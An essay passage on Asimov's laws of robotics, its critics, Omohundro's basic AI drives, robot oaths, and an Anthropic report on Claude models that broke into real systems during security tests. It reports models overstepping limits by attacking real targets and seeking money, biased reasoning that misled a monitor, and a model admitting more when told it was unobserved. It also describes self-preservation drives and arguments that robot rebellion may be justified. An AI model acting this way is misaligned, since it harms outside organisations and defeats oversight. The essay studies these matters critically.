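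Bourne objected to the order of the laws, because the Second and Third Laws require a robot to obey a command that will wreck it, provided no human being comes to harm. He thought this a poor rule because people make many mistakes when they program machines. A computer checks before it deletes a file, and most robots will not move faster or exert more torque than their design allows, "as they should!!" He compared the Third Law to a military chain of command, in which a private goes to his death on an officer's order. This assumes the officer knows more than the private. Even armies make exceptions for field commanders who know the local situation better, and leave a tribunal to decide afterwards who was right.

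Part of this objection is easy to answer. A robot can ask whether its user really means an order, and Clarke thinks the laws would generally allow this. In Asimov's later novels, robots on some worlds have a stronger Third Law and demand a legitimate reason before they destroy themselves. A fixed limit on torque is harder to reconcile with the laws, because the robot keeps refusing however often the user insists. Even if the limit counted as a standing order from the manufacturer, another person could countermand it, because, as Clarke notes, the laws give nobody's orders special status, not even the owner's.

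Clarke also found that the behaviour of Asimov's robots depends on laws that Asimov never listed. Besides the Zeroth Law, he thought a working set would need the following, each subject to the laws above it.

| Further law | The gap it fills |
|---|---|
| A robot may not act unless the laws govern its actions. | A faulty robot could otherwise keep working outside the laws. |
| A robot may not help design or make a robot that the laws do not govern. | Robots may come to build other robots. |
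| A robot must obey the robots placed over it. | The Second Law covers only orders from human beings. |
| A robot must protect the robots placed over it. | The Third Law covers only the robot itself. |
| A robot must perform the duties for which people programmed it. | Owners would otherwise have to keep repeating their orders. |

Even these additions leave gaps. In one of Asimov's novels, a man tells one robot to put a chemical in a glass of milk and another to serve it. The person who drinks the milk dies, though neither robot knowingly harmed anyone. Clarke accepted that his longer list would not always produce the right behaviour, and that its complexity would make the earlier problems worse. He concluded that nobody can reliably constrain robots by devising a set of rules.

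That conclusion is too strong for its evidence. Asimov needed plots, so he looked for cases in which the laws break down. His stories show that the laws are incomplete, as traffic law is, but not how often a robot under them would go wrong. Clarke also expected that any real set of laws would emerge from politics as "fuzzy generalities" that no engineer could program. This is less of a problem now that language models can accept vague rules in English. The conflicts remain, though, because a model can't perform two incompatible duties, however well it interprets them.

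### Whether the laws would wrong the robot

Sloman raised a more basic question, which McCauley had not asked: whether engineers ought to put the laws into robots even if they could. He called the laws "pretty silly" and a form of "racialism or speciesism". Speciesism is prejudice in favour of one's own species. He argued that if a robot were as intelligent as a person, had been around as long, and had as many friends and dependents, it should be subject to the same ethical rules as people and no others. McCauley evidently knew the objection well, since the references in McCauley's article include Sloman's essay "Why Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are Unethical" and G. Worley's "Robot Oppression".

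Sloman's charge hardly applies to the ban on injuring people, which binds human beings too. The laws treat robots unequally by making them obey any human being who gives an order, ranking their own survival low, and protecting only humans under the First Law. His charge also depends heavily on the assumption that a robot's life matters as a person's does. He said separately that a robot unlike us raises only the questions that a dam or a chemical plant raises.

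The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson tried to show that the laws are unsatisfactory whatever a robot's moral status in *Asimov's “Three Laws of Robotics” and Machine Metaethics*, a 2005 symposium paper that she published as a journal article in 2007. She starts from Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", in which a household robot named Andrew wins his freedom in court but still has to follow the Three Laws. When some bullies order him to take off his clothes and dismantle himself, he must obey, because obedience outranks self-protection. He can't fight back without risking injury to them, and he is saved when a friend arrives.

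Her argument has two branches:

1. Suppose that a robot has moral standing, meaning that its interests count in deciding what is right. Then it is immoral to make it a slave, which is what the laws do.
2. Suppose that it has no moral standing. The laws still let people mistreat it, and people who mistreat something that resembles a human being are more likely to mistreat human beings.
3. Either way, the laws are an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics.

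For the first branch, Anderson reviews philosophers' proposed tests for moral standing, including the capacity to suffer, self-consciousness, and the ability to desire a right and to act morally. Andrew passes most of them, if not all, but readers know this only because Asimov wrote him that way. Anderson admits that passing would be very hard to establish in a real robot, since a sceptic could always answer that someone had programmed it to talk that way. So this branch shows that the laws would be wrong for a robot like Andrew, but not whether anyone will ever build one.

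The second branch borrows from Immanuel Kant, who thought that animals have no moral standing but that a man who is cruel to them "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Anderson illustrates this with the bullies, who go on to insult Andrew's rescuer. A scene from a story is thin evidence for a claim about human psychology, and the claim is much less plausible for a robot arm in a factory than for something with a face. The argument also has a logical gap, because the laws are rules for robots and don't give people permission to do anything. A note in the 2007 article concedes this, but adds that without other principles it is natural to read the laws as licensing such treatment. A separate rule against abusing robots would meet much of this objection. So might making robots refuse pointless orders to damage themselves, a change Bourne wanted for purely practical reasons.

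Defenders of the laws can reply that they are product-safety rules for tools, as Asimov said, and that fitting a safety valve to a pressure cooker does not wrong it. This is a good reply for any robot without interests of its own, and Sloman could accept it. It does not answer Andrew's case, where the dispute is about whether he is merely a tool.

The claim that the laws are unjust is independent of the claim that they are unworkable. Andrew's laws work, and the bullies nearly destroy him because he has to obey them. A warehouse robot that cannot tell a person from a pallet cannot apply the laws, but an engineer who tried to install them would not wrong it. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2*, writes that one of the small robots he and his colleagues built appeared to implement the First and Third Laws, in a world containing little more than a hole and some other robots, and presumably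 nobody was wronged there either. Better engineering would therefore not answer Sloman's objection that the laws are unjust, and proof that robots feel nothing would not help a robot choose between two people in danger.

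## Whether robots would rebel, and who answers for their safety

McCauley reassured people who fear a robot uprising that robots would not rebel, even if engineers can't rely on the Three Laws. In his poster, he dismissed the fear of "a marauding species of homicidal robots" and complained that several people had made a name for themselves partly by fanning it.

The references in his 2007 article include some likely candidates. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both expected machines to overtake human intelligence within decades, and mostly looked forward to it. Kevin Warwick, a British engineer, had electronics implanted in his own body and thought people should merge with machines to keep up. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in his April 2000 *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" that robots, engineered organisms and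 microscopic machines might copy themselves, so that a single mistake could spread out of control.

Part of Joy's worry was that people might come to depend on machines, which even a perfect argument against rebellion would not address. He quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, arguing that machines would make better decisions than people, so people would leave more and more decisions to them, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". Kaczynski said explicitly that he was not suggesting the machines would seize power.

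### What would make a robot turn on people

Sloman gave McCauley a reason not to expect a rebellion. In his e-mail on the University of Memphis page, he wrote that intelligent machines could hardly treat people worse than people already treat each other. He blamed dreadful human behaviour on religious intolerance, nationalism, racialism, greed and sadism. He argued that machines would be less likely to act from such motives as they became more intelligent, because they would have "far better goals to pursue".

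Sloman's comparison with people is less reassuring than it sounds, because humans have committed genocide, and a machine that behaved no worse could still be catastrophic. He also gave no reason why intelligence should bring better goals, and many intelligent people have been greedy or cruel. His claim is easier to defend if he means only that robots need not inherit these motives. A factory arm, for example, has no nation and no history of feuds. A language model is a less clear case because it learns from text that people wrote, some of it cruel.

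Sloman's list also omits resistance to mistreatment, a motive that moves decent people. LaBossiere observes in *Sci-Fi AI* that fictional robots often rebel because people mistreat them, and that such a rebellion could be justified. Companies want a servant as capable as a person, but a servant that capable would seem to deserve at least a person's moral status, and would probably know it. Greater intelligence would hardly weaken this motive. Sloman ought to take it seriously because he calls the Three Laws speciesist, though it applies only to a robot that people can wrong.

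The AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord replied to Joy at about the time McCauley was writing. He argued that Joy's case for pessimism about AI and robotics fails, but he did not conclude that the future is bright. He thought people should fear what some of them may do with robots, not the robots themselves. In a note he also argued that the mind is not a computer. If it were, he suggested, fifty years of concerted effort should have produced a machine with human powers of thought, yet no machine could converse as well as a sharp toddler. Language models have since made that example out of date, but Bringsjord said his case against Joy did not depend on the argument about the mind.

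Armed robots support his main point. Brookings' *Isaac Asimov’s Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* points out that protecting people from harm is not the reason anyone puts a missile on a drone. The same article raises the prospect of Osama bin Laden giving orders to a robot that obeys any human being, in which case its obedience would make it dangerous.

### Harm without hostile motives

Arguments about motives can show that robots won't hurt people out of malice, but they don't show that people are safe, because serious harm doesn't require malice. Sabl pairs Frankenstein's monster with the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom floods the house without malice because he cannot stop it from fetching water. Sloman knew that machines can do harm by accident, which is why he compared some robots to dams and chemical plants, but he thought most threats from robots in the foreseeable future would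 be tiny by comparison.

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a general argument that a machine without any hostility could still come into conflict with people. His paper, "The Basic AI Drives", runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a system has a goal and chooses whichever action it predicts will best achieve it.
2. For almost any goal, the system is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, and has more money, energy or computing power.
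3. So it has a reason to protect itself, resist changes to its goal and acquire resources, unless its designers have done something to counteract this.

Omohundro's example is a robot built to play chess. It can't win games once it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a wish to live. If Omohundro is right, engineers will get the self-protection of Asimov's Third Law without designing it, and the hard part will be keeping it below the other two laws. Greed would also arise, as a means to other goals.

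Much of Omohundro's argument depends on its first premise. A robot vacuum cleaner that follows a fixed routine does not plan in this way. A system that has to finish one small job by noon would gain little from hoarding resources and might lose time by trying. Even a system that has a reason to do something may not do it, because other aims can outweigh that reason. The argument establishes a tendency that designers must allow for, but it does not show that robots will revolt.

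In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The instructions told each model to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that released versions have.

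Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. After a fuller investigation, it judged their behaviour misaligned, meaning roughly that the models did not act as their makers intended. The models were reckless and kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm. Their reasoning was also biased, because they tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real.

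Anthropic studied three of the incidents in depth. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as covered by the exercise. When researchers re-ran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. An internal research model concluded that it was on a replica of the whole internet, then corrected its mistake and stopped, though in most re-runs it continued. The most worrying case was Claude Mythos 5, which made extensive efforts to put malicious software where outsiders would install it. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not change its conduct much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

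Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned task. Some of the models tried to stop the task. If that is correct, the incidents show that a machine can do serious harm without being hostile. Mythos 5 also illustrated Omohundro's point about resources on a small scale when it looked for money it needed for its next step.

We can learn less from the incidents about rebellion, because a rebel disobeys and these models were taking their instructions too far. Anthropic also can't be sure what went on inside them. Its analyses of Mythos 5's internal activity weakly suggested that the model's statements might not match its internal state. When researchers questioned the model afterwards, it admitted possible harm more readily if they told it that no outside observer would see the answers. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would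 have missed the incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated.

Anthropic now thinks it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. A model's statements about simulations, for example, do not prove its innocence. The same caution applies to robots that make threats. *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes a humanoid robot called Sophia that, when asked whether it would destroy humans, replied, "Okay, I will destroy humans." This reply is not evidence that Sophia had a plan to do so.

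Anthropic was also judging its own products, though it has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything.

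### The Roboticist's oath

McCauley wanted roboticists to hold themselves to a standard like the Hippocratic Oath that would preserve the spirit of Asimov's laws. His model was the modern version that Louis Lasagna, a dean of medicine at Tufts University, wrote in 1964. Mondaq's *Everything Is Not Terminator* quotes the oath's opening, in which new doctors promise to keep the covenant to the best of their ability and judgment and to respect what earlier physicians learned.

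Brown University's *Who Will Drive the Revolution?* quotes one line of the Roboticist's oath. The roboticist promises to remember that "artificially intelligent machines are for the benefit of humanity" and to try to contribute to the human race by making them.

An oath avoids much of the trouble that Kuffner and Sloman saw in the word "harm", because a roboticist already knows roughly what the word means, and doctors have managed with equally vague promises. But the line about benefiting humanity gives no standard for judging whether a robot does so, and an engineer who designs armed drones could recite it sincerely.

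McCauley also suggested ways to build safety constraints into robots, so he did not expect good intentions to be enough. Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and David Woods of Ohio State University went further in this direction in 2009, with three "laws of responsible robotics". In paraphrase:

1. People may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it, taken as one system, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
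2. A robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles.
3. A robot must have enough independence to protect itself, provided that it hands over control smoothly and that this is consistent with the other two laws.

Under Murphy and Woods's laws, a robot no longer has to obey everyone. It may ignore a hacker, or ask someone who exceeds their authority to have a superior confirm the order. Murphy and Woods also recommended that a robot return home if it loses its radio signal, and that it carry a recorder like an aircraft's black box. Engineers can't predict which disturbance a robot will meet, but they can be nearly certain that it will meet one, so they can't excuse an accident by calling it unpredictable. Bourne's point that a robot can never foresee everything is therefore a reason for engineers to prepare for failure.

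Murphy had seen how Asimov's laws can mislead the people who build robots. CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), Murphy's post on a rescue-robotics website, describes a researcher who told the press that a robot met the First Law because it could avoid people. The robot was avoiding their body heat, so it might not have avoided a person in a thick coat, and anyone who believed the researcher would have had no reason to worry about that danger.

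In 2010, a group convened by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public research funder, drew up five Principles of Robotics. Under these principles, humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and people must be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. Designers should make robots safe and secure, keep them within existing law, and not disguise their machine nature to exploit vulnerable users. They also should not design robots mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security, an exception that exempts the armed robots that best support Bringsjord's warning.

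The EPSRC group objected to Asimov's laws because they tell robots how to behave, as if robots were people, whereas real laws must address the people who design and use robots. Public fear helped bring the group together. Bryson (2016), who took part, reports in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the funders worried the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. McCauley similarly expected fear to be a hurdle. But a code can calm the public without making any robot safer, which raises the question of what a pledge would change.

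### What a pledge can and cannot do

Others have since called for oaths. Siafakas, in *Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?*, argues that scientists' personal responsibility could help keep AI beneficial. *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say* (Suskind, 2025), a surgeon's article in TIME, begins at a son's medical school white-coat ceremony, where Suskind thought of AI engineers, whose decisions will shape human health and thought at least as profoundly as doctors' do.

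The draft oath in the University of Oxford's *Oxford Oath and open letter text* is more specific than McCauley's line. Those who take it promise to make their work "governable", to build with restraint and to describe their work honestly. The accompanying letter says that intelligence does not give artificial systems the same moral worth as human beings. Sloman might hesitate to accept that claim, at least for a robot with a life like ours.

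One objection is that nobody enforces an oath. A doctor who harms patients can lose the licence to practise, but an engineer generally needs no licence to train an AI model. Even medicine relies little on the Hippocratic Oath, which most medical schools no longer require, according to Mondaq. An engineer's oath also doesn't bind the employer, and if one engineer refuses a task, a manager can give it to another. The Oxford letter concedes that individuals vary widely in their power "to effect change or speak out".

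A defender could reply that an oath works alongside regulation and supports engineers who object. An engineer who has sworn it can appeal to a standard that colleagues share, which is harder to dismiss than a private scruple. If enough colleagues have sworn it too, the manager will struggle to replace an engineer who refuses. Courts and regulators can also draw on a profession's own account of good practice. The reply would be stronger if the oath were already widespread and the law protected people who refused, but a personal pledge cannot bring about either by itself.

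The break-ins at Anthropic point to another limit of McCauley's oath. An oath governs what people knowingly do, and nobody seems to have known about the problems that led to the break-ins. They could easily have happened even if everyone involved had sworn the oath and meant it. An outside partner built the tests, and a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed how severe the models' faults were, and the company could not trace the biased reasoning to any single cause in training.

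Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. This fits the approach of Murphy and Woods, under which someone would have assumed that the isolation might fail and checked it. Anthropic has since hardened its test environments, extended its monitoring and set requirements for outside partners. Only an organisation can take most of these measures, so the duty has to bind companies as well as their engineers.

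### The place of machine ethics

Wikipedia's *Ethics of artificial intelligence* distinguishes machine ethics, which is about how machines behave, from roboethics, which is about how people design, build and treat them. McCauley made roboticists, rather than robots, responsible for safety, which moved the duty from machine ethics to roboethics. But roboticists still need machine ethics to fulfill it. A household robot acts when its maker isn't there, so the maker can keep a promise of safety only by building a robot that judges well enough on its own. Anthropic likewise holds that Claude should behave appropriately when other safeguards fail.

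On this view, a robot constitution is a safety component, like a brake. If it fails, the manufacturer is responsible and cannot plead that the robot knew the rule and broke it. This view would be harder to defend for a robot like Andrew in "The Bicentennial Man", who can understand a duty and has interests of his own. He would then bear some of the responsibility, and his maker would be more like a parent than a manufacturer. Sloman advised educating and socialising machines with human-like intelligence as we do people, once we have found a way to do so that no longer produces "human monsters".
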